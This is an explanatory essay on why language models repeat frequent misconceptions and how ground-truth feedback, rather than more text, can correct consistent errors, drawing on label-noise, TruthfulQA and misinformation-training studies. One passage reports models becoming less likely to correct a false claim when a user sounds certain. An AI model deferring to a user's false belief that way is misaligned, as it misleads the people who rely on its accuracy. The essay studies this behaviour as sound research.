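# Ground-truth feedback and the correction of systematic errors in trained models

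## Systematic errors and what ground-truth feedback means

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a very large collection of text that people have written. Some of that text is wrong, and some of the errors recur often. For example, many people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of how AI systems come to mislead people, mentions this belief as one of the common misconceptions that language models repeat. Suppose that one hundred passages in a training collection answer the question "Does cracking your knuckles cause arthritis?", and that seventy wrongly answer yes and thirty correctly answer no.

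Ground-truth feedback is information about the right answer that comes from somewhere other than the model and the text that misled it. For the claim that knuckle cracking causes arthritis, one source would be a study comparing the joints of people who do and do not crack their knuckles. Training on such feedback might remove errors that training on more text would only reinforce, depending on how the model learned them.

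### How a model comes to answer yes

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text (a word or part of a word) from the pieces before it. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* points out that the model absorbs errors and outdated information from this text along with knowledge. In fine-tuning, developers train the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions with good answers attached. In reinforcement learning, the model produces the answers itself, each answer gets a score, called the reward, and training makes higher-scoring answers more likely. Many writers count reinforcement learning as a kind of fine-tuning, but the important distinction here is between training that imitates existing answers and training that scores answers the model has just produced.

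Prediction drives a model towards the frequencies of its data. The usual penalty in pretraining, the cross-entropy loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. If the model gives probability *p* to "yes", its average penalty over the hundred passages is

L(*p*) = −0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*).

The slope of this curve is −0.7/*p* + 0.3/(1 − *p*), which is zero at *p* = 0.7, so the penalty is lowest when the model matches the split. A model that was certain of "yes" would receive an unlimited penalty on the thirty correct passages, and one that was certain of "no" would receive it on the other seventy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare a model in this state to a weather forecaster whose probabilities are accurate, so that it rains on about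 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain. The formula contains no term for joints or medical evidence. *AI Deception* notes that predicting how a text will continue is a different goal from modelling the world accurately.

The match is an idealisation because it leaves out context. A model may well learn that "no" is more likely to follow the question in a rheumatology textbook and "yes" in a chat about bad habits. The 70% applies when the question appears without such cues.

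Developers commonly turn a model's probabilities into an answer in one of two ways. They can have the model give its most probable answer, which here is "yes" every time, so it is always wrong. Or they can have it sample, drawing an answer at random in proportion to the probabilities, which here makes it wrong 70% of the time. Researchers use both. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues, 2026), a study of out-of-date answers, used the model's most probable answer for most purposes and drew ten samples per question only for methods that require variation.

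A correction affects sampled answers and the most probable answer differently. If training lowers the probability of a wrong "yes" from 70% to 55%, sampled answers improve noticeably, but the most probable answer does not change. If the probability falls further to 45%, the most probable answer goes from always wrong to always right, although sampling still gives the wrong answer nearly half the time. A report that a correction "worked" therefore means little unless readers know which kind of answer was measured.

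Reinforcement learning adjusts the model according to the scores its sampled answers receive. If the model answers the knuckle question ten times, it will produce about seven yeses and three noes. If each "no" scores 1 and each "yes" scores 0, training raises the probability of "no", even though "no" is in the minority. Unless something else limits it, training keeps pushing the model towards whichever answer scores higher on average, regardless of how often each answer appears in any text. A scorer who believes the myth would therefore drive the model past 70% "yes" and towards certainty.

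### Systematic and random error

The distinction between systematic and random error comes from the science of measurement and is older than machine learning. CEOS's *Systematic Error*, a reference page for people who calibrate satellite instruments, gives the standard definition of systematic error as the part of the error that, over repeated measurements, "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". Random error is the part that varies unpredictably, and the JCGM, the international committee responsible for measurement vocabulary, adds that its average is generally taken to be zero. If you weigh yourself ten times on a jittery scale, the mean will be close to your weight. But if the scale reads two kilograms heavy, weighing yourself ten times will only make you more confident in the wrong figure.

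Answers are not usually numbers, so the definitions need a small adjustment. A systematic error recurs in the same form in the same kind of case, so one could predict it from the case. A random error takes a form that nobody could predict from the case, so many such errors will differ from one another. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe an example of random error in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked a model three times for Kalai's birthday, and it gave three different dates, all wrong.

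At the same error rate, scattered errors can do less harm than systematic ones. Suppose the training text gives somebody's birthday a hundred times, again with thirty right and seventy wrong, but the wrong ones are slips scattered over the other 364 dates. Hardly any wrong date appears more than once or twice, so the right date, at 30%, is by far the most probable answer. A model that gives its most probable answer is therefore always right, though a sampled answer is still wrong 70% of the time. The knuckle question has only one wrong answer, so all seventy mistakes land on it and make it the most probable answer.

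Repeated sampling does not help there either, because the majority vote converges on the answer the model already favours. On the knuckle question, the majority of three sampled answers is wrong 78% of the time, and the majority of eleven is wrong 92% of the time.

Lack of data causes many random errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that even a model trained on flawless text would have to guess at facts it saw only once, such as an obscure person's birthday, whereas models rarely get country capitals wrong, which the text repeats constantly. Systematic errors come from plentiful data. A model learns the knuckle myth through repetition, just as it learns the capital of Italy. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a set of questions designed to expose such errors, introduced the name "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that are likely given the training text, and inferred that a model that learns its text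 better should produce more of them. In the example, a model that learns better gets closer to 70%.

People who label data make both kinds of error, and here one further point is needed. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the error in a label as a sum,

ε = β + ρ + σ,

where β belongs to the item (a confusing question trips up everyone), ρ to the person (a lack of medical training, say) and σ to the occasion (fatigue, a noisy room). The effects of item and person recur, and those of the occasion do not. But a personal leaning is systematic only relative to that person. Twenty labellers with twenty different leanings will partly cancel out, while twenty who all grew up with the same myth will not. What counts for a model is whether the error survives averaging over the whole source of its training signal.

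### Ground truth, proxies and consistent signals

The term "ground truth" came into machine learning from remote sensing, where it meant data gathered on the earth's surface to calibrate overhead instruments. In machine learning, it means the correct answer as determined by something other than the model and the data that caused its errors.

Nobody has access to the truth itself, only to further measurements. Metrologists define a systematic error against a reference, which may be the true value, but may also be a reading from a standard with negligible uncertainty, or simply an agreed value. Ground truth in the training of models is mostly like the reading from a standard. It has small errors of its own, but they differ from the errors being corrected. The importance of this difference is easy to underrate. A second language model trained on much the same web pages may be very accurate in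 general but share the first model's error about knuckles, and so be no help in correcting it.

The truth is often hard to determine, so developers use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what they care about. Readers' approval of an answer is a proxy for its correctness. It is a decent proxy for many questions, but a bad one for this one if seven in ten readers believe the myth.

A corrective signal is any training input, whether text, label or score, that favours the right answer over a learned wrong one. It is consistent if it does so on average wherever the case arises. For scores, this means that the right answer's average score in that case is higher than the wrong answer's. A grader need not be very accurate to meet this standard. One who judges the knuckle question correctly only 60% of the time accepts "no" with probability 0.6 and "yes" with probability 0.4, and the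 gap of 0.2 (which the discrimination index measures) favours the right answer. But a grader who is right on 95% of all questions and wrong about knuckles every time gives no consistent corrective signal on the knuckle question, where the model needs one.

### Three faults of a corrective signal

Corrections can fail because they are rare. If ten correct passages are added to the original hundred, "yes" still accounts for 70 of 110, or 64%, so the most probable answer stays wrong. Adding more correct passages would eventually help.

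Corrections can also contradict each other. If fifty new passages answer no and fifty answer yes, the share of "yes" falls to 60%. With a thousand on each side it falls to 51%, and adding more evenly divided passages never brings it below half. The problem is more severe in reinforcement learning, because if a grader accepts both answers equally often, the feedback on average pushes the model in neither direction. It helps to find out why the corrections disagree and to shift the balance toward the correct answer.

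The worst fault a feedback signal can have is to share the model's error. If 70% of the graders believe the myth, "yes" scores 0.7 on average and "no" scores 0.3, so each additional round of grading strengthens the mistake. This fault is also hard to detect from the feedback itself. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a benchmark of scanned documents, explains that automatic searches for wrong labels can miss it because they rely on the confidence of a model trained on those same labels. Where most of the errors point one way, the model is confident of the wrong convention. Only feedback from a different source can help correct the error.

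### Hard cases

Some facts change after people write them down. Elbadry and colleagues represent such a fact as a list of office-holders with start and end dates, so the right answer depends on the date in the question. One of their models, trained on text up to September 2022, named Tuchel as the coach of the football club PSG in 2026, when the coach was Luis Enrique. They call this stale recall and distinguish it from confabulation, where the name appears nowhere on the list. Stale recall is a systematic error under the definition above, since anyone who knows when the training text ends and when the coach changed could predict it. The training passages were correct when written, but the definitions still hold if "the same kind of case" includes the date. The date matters for feedback too, since an answer key that was right in 2021 may now contain the same error as the model.

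Ground truth is harder to define for contested judgements. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) accepts that some questions, such as the capital of Italy, have a single right answer, but argues that for many questions about language, two or more readings are plausible. Chew and colleagues use the example of whether the remark "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. Two people can consistently apply different thresholds without either making a mistake. If 70% of people find the remark offensive and 30% do not, a model that reproduces that split has made no error for ground truth to correct.

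A question belongs in this class only if nothing but further opinion could settle it. People disagree about the knuckle question too, but it does not belong here because something other than opinion could settle it. Chew and colleagues offer a statistical aid for telling the two kinds apart. If disagreement is concentrated on items that everyone finds hard, the labellers are probably aiming at one truth. If it is concentrated among particular people and pairs of people, they are probably applying several standards. Chew and colleagues expect many tasks to be a mixture. A contested question can sometimes be replaced with a different one that has an answer, such as what share of a given group would take offence.

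The third awkward case is an answer key that is wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, describe how the labels in benchmarks, the standard question sets for testing models, stay fixed after release and carry their errors into later benchmarks. They trace the errors to mechanical labelling rules, mistakes inherited from an earlier source, and questions with no single defensible answer. In one example, the reference answer on Japanese business etiquette includes the claim that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

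Under the definition used here, an answer key is a signal that is supposed to carry ground truth. It can have any of the faults above, even if a benchmark treats it as ground truth. An isolated misprint is a random error and will do little harm among thousands of correct entries. A faulty labelling rule can do more harm, because it produces the same mistake wherever it applies and a model can learn the rule.

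Finding such entries raises the problem of independence again. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) looked at medical exam questions that all twelve of their models had missed, and flagged those where at least eight gave the same answer. Such agreement may mean that the key is wrong, but it may equally mean that the models share an error. Someone who can check the medicine has to decide which.

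### The argument in five premises

With these terms the case for ground-truth feedback is short.

1. Training on text reproduces the regularities of that text, including how often each answer follows a question.
2. A consistent error is a regularity of this kind, and a model learns it as it learns a fact.
3. Corrections that are rare, or that contradict one another, do not change the answer the model has learned.
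4. Scoring the model's own answers against the truth can change it, because the scores depend on which answer is right and not on which is common.
5. Tests, real-world outcomes and human graders can supply such scores, as long as they do not share the error.

If all five premises hold, ground-truth feedback can reverse mistakes that more text of the same sort would leave in place. Each premise could be false, or true only within limits. Models might favour the truth more than the frequencies in their data would predict, perhaps because true statements fit together better than false ones. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) uses a model that merely matches frequencies as the baseline for detecting such a preference. A few corrections might outweigh many errors if the model has learned to give more weight to the sources they come from. Scoring can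 only reward answers the model produces, and a model that answered "no" one time in a million, instead of three times in ten, would almost never produce the correct answer. The proviso in the fifth premise is probably the hardest to check, since nobody can distinguish the scores of a grader who knows the medicine from those of one who believes the myth without examining the joints.

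## Why models discard random mistakes but learn consistent ones

In the birthday example, wrong dates outnumbered the right one but were so scattered that the right date was still the most probable answer. Trained models show the same effect. The clearest early demonstrations, from 2017, used image classifiers rather than language models. The effect is easy to see in classifiers because they choose among a few labels and the experimenters know the true label of every image.

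### Classifiers trained on mostly wrong labels

Guan, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Who Said What*, trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of such images. Before training, they gave each label a fixed chance of changing to one of the other nine digits, picked at random. An image kept its wrong label throughout, so the network could not average out the mistake by being trained on the same image with a different label. With every label correct, the network misread 1.01% of the test images. With half the labels wrong it misread 2.29%, and with 80% wrong it misread 8.23%, so it was far more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

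Random errors still make each label less informative. Guan and colleagues estimated this loss using mutual information, which measures how much a label reduces uncertainty about the true digit. With ten equally common digits, a correct label removes all the uncertainty, which is ln 10, or about 2.3 units. A label that is right 20% of the time and otherwise random removes only 0.044 units. By this measure, 60,000 such labels should be worth about 1,150 correct ones, and in practice about 1,000 correct labels gave a similar result.

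Guan and colleagues conclude that a network can outperform its teacher, "provided the teacher's errors are random". The same arithmetic shows why they needed this condition. Suppose the wrong 80% of labels followed a fixed code, with every mislabeled 3 marked as an 8, every mislabeled 8 as a 5, and so on. These labels would carry about 1.8 units of information, roughly forty times as much as the random ones, because anyone who knew the code could mostly undo it. But nothing in the training data shows which labels are correct, so with 80% of the 3s labeled as 8s, the network would learn to classify 3s as 8s.

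In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added up to 100 randomly labelled digits for each correctly labelled one, and their best network still classified over 90% of the test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a harder collection of small photographs in ten classes, a network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for each correct one. Networks needed more correct labels when the proportion of random labels was higher. To classify 90% of digits correctly, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

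They then made the errors gradually less random, with twenty noisy labels for each correct one. They began with the noise spread evenly and shifted it towards particular wrong digits, until the most common wrong label for a digit was as frequent as the right one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under even noise until near the end of this range, then fell. Whether the most common wrong digit looked like the right one made little difference.

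### Counting votes

All these results make sense if each training label counts as a vote and the answer with the most votes wins. When 80% of the labels are randomly wrong, the right digit gets 20% of the votes and each wrong digit gets about 9%. When 100 random labels surround each correct one, the right digit gets about 11 votes in 101 (the correct label, plus about ten random ones that happen to match it) and each of the others gets about ten. That lead is narrow, but it is enough over thousands of images. When the noise favors one wrong digit, the right digit loses its lead at exactly the point where Rolnick and colleagues saw accuracy fall.

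Rolnick and colleagues also suggest how training averages out random mistakes. A network learns in small steps, each of which averages the corrections from a batch of examples. The corrections from random wrong labels point in different directions and roughly cancel out, while those from right labels point the same way. With a large enough batch, random noise makes each step towards the truth smaller without changing its direction. Consistent wrong labels don't cancel out, so they change the direction of the step.

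Each image in the experiment by Guan and colleagues had only one label, however, and in the worst case most of those labels were wrong. The correct labels that outweigh an image's wrong label must therefore come from other images. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018), in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*, found that a network's output for a new image closely resembles the mix of labels on the most similar training images, so its answer tends to be the most common label among them.

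The right label's lead over the wrong ones among similar images roughly predicts how much label noise a network will tolerate. Suppose that all the neighbours of an image truly belong to one class, and that a fraction γ of their labels is redrawn uniformly at random from *L* classes. The right label then has a share of 1 − γ + γ/*L* and each wrong label has γ/*L*, so the lead is 1 − γ, which is positive for any γ below 1. If each class is instead mislabelled only as one fixed partner class, the shares are 1 − γ and γ, and the lead of 1 − 2γ reaches zero when γ is 50%. Drory and colleagues found much the same in their experiments. Under uniform noise, accuracy dropped noticeably only as γ approached 90%, where the lead is small enough for chance to overturn it in some neighbourhoods. With fixed partners, accuracy held until γ reached about 50%, after which the network learned the wrong labels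 instead of the right ones.

Their last experiment comes closest to systematic error in practice. They grouped similar images of the same class into clusters and gave every image in a chosen cluster the same wrong label, much as an annotator might label every poodle a cat but label other dogs correctly. When 20% of the labels were wrong in this way, accuracy on the digits fell to about 80%, but it stayed near 100% when the same share of wrong labels was scattered. Correct labels outnumbered wrong ones four to one overall, but the images most similar to a poodle are mostly other poodles, which all have the wrong label. A low overall error rate in a dataset therefore offers little protection against an error concentrated in one kind of case.

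Drory and colleagues call their formula a first-order approximation for networks. It is limited in practice because a network that trains long enough can memorise individual wrong labels, so they stopped training early to prevent this. All of the noise in these experiments was artificial, and researchers dispute what such results imply for human raters.

### One problem, two solutions

Language models learn from text, where an answer is a string of words or symbols and can be wrong in many more than nine ways. To test whether the same pattern holds for them, Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics. A program generated 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. Each problem appeared twice in the training text, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

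In one version of the text, each wrong solution contained a random slip, such as 6*x* + 15 − 4*x* = 2*x* + 11 instead of 2*x* + 15. In the other, every wrong solution to a given type of problem followed the same false rule, such as *a*(*b* + *c*) = *ab* + *c*. Right and wrong solutions were equally common in both versions, so any difference between the resulting models should come from the form of the errors.

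Krestnikov's main measure is the share of probability that a model gives to the right solution, out of the total for that solution and every wrong one that the program could have written for the problem:

share = P(right) / (P(right) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …).

A model that only matched the frequencies in its training text would score 50%, however many kinds of wrong solution the text contained. A higher score means that training leads the model to produce right solutions at a higher rate than they occur in the text.

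Earlier work usually compared the right answer with a single wrong one, which overstates how strongly models favor the right answer. Suppose a problem has twelve possible random errors, the average here, and a model gives half its probability to the right solution and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones. Each wrong solution gets about 4%, so the right one wins every pairwise comparison, even though the model is no more likely to be right than wrong. In the largest of the main models, the right solution beat the wrong one from the training text in 87.4% of pairs, but its share of the probability was only 59.0%.

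The table gives this share for four model sizes, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and how often the models' most probable solutions were right.

| Parameters | Share for the right solution, random errors | Share for the right solution, one false rule | Generated solutions right, random errors | Generated solutions right, one false rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 31.1% | 20.8% |
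| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 46.7% | 31.7% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 50.5% | 36.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 52.8% | 35.5% |

At 86 million parameters, training favoured the right solution over random errors by nine points more than frequency alone would predict. When the errors all followed a single false rule, the right solution had no such advantage, and its share was 48.8%. This is slightly below half because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter strings tend to receive more probability. When the two solutions had the same length, the right solution's share was 49.3%.

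Very small models spread probability over solutions that never occurred in their training text, so their low shares in the random condition do not indicate a preference for errors. When Krestnikov trained models on similar problems without errors, the smallest gave the right solution a share of only 64.1%, and the largest gave it 99.7%. A second collection of problems, made by a different program, gave a share of 59.4% at 86 million parameters, and the preference for correct solutions was already visible at 12 million.

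At 86 million parameters, models trained on random errors solved 52.8% of test problems, and models trained on the false rule solved 35.5%. Neither kind solved any of the multi-step arithmetic problems, which lowered both figures. On factoring alone, the figures were 70.4% and 38.3%. Much of this gap probably arises because random errors spread probability over many wrong solutions, while the false rule concentrates it on one. A correct solution with half the probability easily beats a dozen wrong ones that split the other half, but only ties with a single wrong one that has all of it.

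A tie is also easy to break. When Krestnikov made the false rule more common than the true one, at 60 to 40, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80 to 20 in 90%. The pairwise test is fair here because the false rule produces only one wrong solution per problem. In ordinary text, the relative popularity of the competing facts also matters.

Random errors had a different effect, even when they outnumbered right solutions. With four random errors for each right solution, an 86-million-parameter model assigned the right solution 36.1% of the probability, more than its 20% share of the solutions. The first premise therefore needs a small amendment, at least for these models: training reproduces the frequencies of the text, but gives somewhat less probability to errors that the model cannot predict.

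### Errors that only look random

Krestnikov then tested predictability directly, using larger models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. In these texts, a multiplication problem could have many different wrong answers, and each version of the text used a different method to pick one. In the random version, the program picked one by chance. In another, it added one of ten fixed offsets to the true product, using the last digit of a number in the problem to choose the offset. A casual reader would see many different mistakes in both versions.

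At 474 million parameters, the right answer had a share of 54.9% against random errors but 43.4% against errors that followed the last digit. The share was about 49% when the choice of offset depended on two or three digits, which made the pattern harder to learn. When the choice depended on a calculation with every number in the problem, the models never learned the pattern, and the share was 54.8%, almost the same as for random errors.

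Whether an error is systematic therefore depends on the model learning from it. Anyone who knew the calculation could perfectly predict the errors in that last version, but to these models they were effectively random. A more capable model might learn the calculation, and would then learn the error from the same text. Varied mistakes may not cancel out if something visible in each case determines which mistake appears.

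When Krestnikov compared only the right answer and the wrong answer given by the rule, the right answer still had 65.1% of the probability. The 43.4% is below half because the models also gave some probability to other wrong answers. They may have moved towards the false system or just been less confident in the arithmetic, and the saved results are not enough to tell which.

One false rule did worse than the right solution, although it was as consistent as any other. It added the same fixed offset to the first multiplication in a solution and left all the later steps correct. The right solution had a share of 55.6% against this rule at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. Krestnikov has no explanation, but a separate experiment may offer a clue. When checks from other areas of mathematics were added to problems with a consistent error, the smallest models preferred the right solution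 in 70.9% of pairs, up from 47.2%. Consistent errors may be weaker where they conflict with correct material nearby. But Krestnikov measured this result only in pairs, so some of it may be the inflation described above.

The paper's first version argued that models favour the truth because true solutions compress better, meaning that a short rule can generate all of them. If so, the preference for truth should grow as the false system becomes more complex. An experiment seemed to confirm this claim, but the win rates were inflated. The right solution won 47% of pairs against one false rule, 79% against two and 90% against ten, while its share of the probability was 47.9% with one rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten. The extra rules had only divided the wrong probability into smaller pieces. A second experiment, which gave a single false rule more and more constants to store, also failed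 to support the claim. Krestnikov withdrew it, along with the claims that consistent errors push the right answer below chance and that models of every size prefer the truth.

The finding concerns small models and artificial mathematics. The largest model had 3.08 billion parameters and completed less than half of one pass through its training text, and most of the results for models above a billion parameters rest on two training runs. The preference against random errors may also depend on the design of the network, since a 413-million-parameter model with an older design barely showed it. The result for consistent errors held up better, including on real prose. Krestnikov copied 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and changed every "France" in the copy to "Japan", every "Paris" to "Tokyo", and so on. Models trained on equal amounts of both versions preferred the true paragraph in 46% to 49% of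 pairs, so they had not filtered out the false version.

### Popular misconceptions in real text

Nobody controls the mix of right and wrong answers on the web, so evidence from natural text is less direct. *TruthfulQA* introduced the first systematic test in 2021, a set of 817 questions. The best model of the time, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 prompted to be truthful, avoided false statements on 58% of them, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Answers such as "No comment" counted as truthful, so the gap was wider for answers that were both true and informative, which made up 21% of the model's answers and 87% of the person's.

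Larger models were usually less truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. When researchers asked GPT-3 what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version's answer was that a mirror is a piece of glass, and the largest version's was that you get seven years of bad luck. The larger model had learned its training text better, including the superstitions in it.

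Another possible explanation is that the questions may have exploited some quirk of GPT-3, such as trouble with unusual wording, because the researchers had discarded some draft questions that it answered correctly. Three checks count against this. A different family of models, which had played no part in choosing the questions, showed the same trend. When the researchers changed one to three words to turn a question into ordinary trivia, larger models did better than small ones. Paraphrasing the original questions barely changed the scores.

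The trend has since reversed. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, published by the benchmark's creators in January 2025, reported that the most capable models now tended to score highest, and that the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to the human level. It attributed much of the improvement to post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. Models with only pretraining scored well below chat models of similar general ability, which fits the argument that imitation preserves common errors and a different kind of training can remove them.

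But another finding in the same report fits poorly with the second premise. Even models with only pretraining now do better on these questions as they get larger, although a better imitator of the same text should repeat more of its errors. The text may have changed, since web pages about whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis are now quite likely to have been written to debunk the idea. Larger models may also be better at recognising contexts where a careful answer follows. In either case, a model could give more correct answers while still matching its data, but the report does not test these explanations.

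TruthfulQA scores also need some care because, in the original multiple-choice version, several wrong options often paraphrased one another, which made the right one stand out. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that a simple set of rules could score 79.6% with the question hidden. The benchmark's creators replaced this version with a choice between one right and one wrong answer. They found that nearly all models scored higher on the new version, which suggests that few had been exploiting the flaw.

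The new version has its own flaw. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that ignores the question and uses only six surface features of each answer, such as its length and the number of negative words. It picked out right answers with 68.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The classifier relied mostly on negative words, which makes sense for a test of misconceptions, since the truth is often that something does not happen. Namjoo and colleagues report that contemporary models approach the human level on this version, but a model that had only learned to favour denials would also do well. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) notes that public benchmarks assume models have not seen the questions during training, but TruthfulQA has been on the web since 2021, so they may have.

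Results on other false claims are less encouraging. *Phare LLM benchmark V2 (December 2025)* (Combessie, 2025), which announced an evaluation of models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, concluded that newer models were not always better on factual accuracy and resistance to misinformation. The Decoder reported that in an earlier round of the same benchmark, some models became up to 15% less likely to correct a false claim when the user sounded certain of it. The larger models from Anthropic and Meta were much less sensitive to this.

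Models may also do worse on myths that attract less attention. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) tested people and several language models, including the now dated GPT-4, on 28 statements about autism. The models were wrong 44.8% of the time and the people 36.2%. The models did better than people on widely debunked myths, such as the claim that screen use causes autism, but worse on claims about the feelings and abilities of autistic people, such as the claim that they have no empathy. About a fifth of the human participants were close to someone with autism and could draw on experience that the models lacked. The pattern also fits the vote-counting account, because scientists have published many corrections of the screen-time myth and probably far fewer of the others.

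## Why a few corrections do not override a frequent error

Published corrections may explain why models do better on the screen-time myth, but a few corrections would not override a frequent error in a model that simply matches the frequencies in its text. Suppose that a training collection contains 1,000 statements on some question, all in the same kind of context, and that 900 of them make the same false claim while 100 give the truth. The best-fitting predictor gives the truth a probability of 10%. Doubling the number of true statements raises this to 200 in 1,100, or 18%, and the most probable answer is still the false one. The true answer becomes the most probable only when true statements outnumber false ones, which would take more than 800 additional true statements.

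More generally, giving the truth a share *s* of the probability against 900 false statements takes

*t* = 900 × *s* / (1 − *s*)

true statements. A share of one half takes 900, a share of 90% takes 8,100, and a share of 99% takes 89,100. Errors in sampled answers therefore become rare only after an enormous number of corrections, long after the most probable answer has turned right.

### Tests of the arithmetic

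Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, ran an experiment close to this example. They took two small pretrained language models and trained them further on short statements about capital cities. For 11 countries in each run, the text contained 465 statements of the true capital and a larger number of false ones, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They then checked which of the two cities the model assigned a higher probability. With 500 false statements per country, it was the false capital in 54.5% of cases. With 1,000, it was the false capital in every case. The ratio of false to true statements roughly predicts these results. At 500 to 465 the counts are nearly equal, so small differences between countries can determine which city is more probable, while at more than two to one the false city should be more probable for every country.

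The tally works only if it excludes most of the models' earlier training data. The true capitals presumably appeared many times in pretraining, but this did little to keep the models from learning false ones. Recent training seems to count for more than old training, so the ratio of correct to incorrect statements matters most in the text the model is currently learning from.

Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested a wider range of mixtures of true and false text. They chose 52 facts, such as which animal runs fastest, and paired each right answer (the cheetah) with a plausible wrong one (the tiger). They wrote both versions in several styles, including news reports and forum posts, and used them to train models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. When 10% of the new text was false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half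 the text was false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% was false. In most conditions, another quarter to a third of the answers matched neither version.

This experiment added errors instead of correcting them. But the truth had no advantage over a single consistent false rule in the models Krestnikov trained, so a correction that makes up 10% of the new text about a myth should have about as little effect as the 10% of false statements had here.

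Some results fit a simple tally less well. The false versions displaced common, concrete facts more easily than specialised ones, although common facts should have had more support from pretraining. Answers also tended to flip abruptly after long stretches without change. This is partly expected, because the most probable answer changes as soon as one probability overtakes another, but Churina and colleagues suspect that learning also has a threshold. In either case, a developer who adds corrections and sees no change in the answers can't tell whether the corrections are failing or about to work without also measuring the probabilities.

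An experiment in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) also supports the claim that relative frequency is the cause. Every run started from the same saved model and differed only in how often a cue in short biographies, such as an institution, appeared with each of two people. The more often training had paired the cue with the wrong person, the more strongly the model later preferred that person.

### Corrections in a context of their own

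So far, the true and false statements have all appeared in the same kind of context, but real corrections rarely appear in the same contexts as the errors. People debunk myths in textbooks and fact-checking columns but repeat them in conversation, and a model can learn this difference.

Where corrections appear can matter more than how many there are. Suppose that 80 of the 100 true statements are in medical textbooks, alongside 20 false ones, and the other 20 are in casual chat, alongside 880 false ones. A model that can distinguish the two contexts gives the truth a probability of 80% in textbooks and about 2% (20 in 900) in chat, where most people will ask the question. If the corrections had been spread evenly, the probability in chat would have been 10%. Adding another 1,000 true statements to the textbooks raises the probability there to 98% but does not change it in chat.

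Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, showed that models can learn to distinguish more truthful sources from less truthful ones. They trained small models from scratch on equations, each labelled with the name of an invented author. Every operator had a true and a false meaning. Some authors used the true meanings at least 80% of the time, and others at most 20%. The trained models gave true answers more probability when the equation carried the name of a more truthful author, even for operators they had never seen used by that author. This worked reliably only when several authors were truthful about the same operators, so that the model could group them.

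They found signs of the same thing in Alpaca, a chat model of the time. A simple classifier could predict better than chance whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful from the model's internal activations as it processed the question. Fine-tuning Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions also raised its truthfulness on unrelated ones from 39% to 74%, so a modest set of well-chosen labels can sometimes fix errors that many scattered corrections leave in place.

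A correction could have more effect if the model has learned to rely on its source. An experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023) used invented news outlets that gave conflicting descriptions of the same chatbots. The fine-tuning text also included descriptions with no outlet named, most of which agreed with one of the outlets. The model learned to give that outlet's answers. A correction from a source with a good record may therefore have as much effect as several from other sources. But the "reliability" the model learned was only agreement with the rest of its text. If most of the text on a subject repeats a myth, the outlets that repeat it will look reliable too.

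A distinguishing context may also be too small to prevent the error. In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied pairs of true facts that share much of their wording. They asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", and it named Kaplan, who wrote a different and better-known paper on scaling laws. A model that matched frequencies within each context would not make this mistake, since the full title identifies the paper. Zhang and colleagues' explanation is that the more common fact overshadows the rarer one, so the model answers as if the few distinguishing words were missing.

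They measured how this depends on popularity. Let *P* be the number of statements of the common fact divided by the number of statements of the rare one. Let *R* be how often the model gives the common answer to a question about the rare fact, divided by how often it gives that answer where it belongs. They found that

*R*(*P*) = α log(*P* / *P*c),

where α and *P*c are constants that they fitted to their results. *P*c is the ratio at which the predicted error rate is zero. Above it, every doubling of the ratio adds the same amount, α log 2, to the error rate.

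To test the formula, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial sentences, with ratios from 2:1 to 100:1. They found that errors also increased with model size and with the length of the whole question relative to its distinguishing words, following laws of the same form. They then used the fitted laws to predict the error rates of existing models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, after fine-tuning on invented facts. The predictions had an average relative error of 8.0%, equivalent to predicting an error rate of 54% when the actual rate is 50%.

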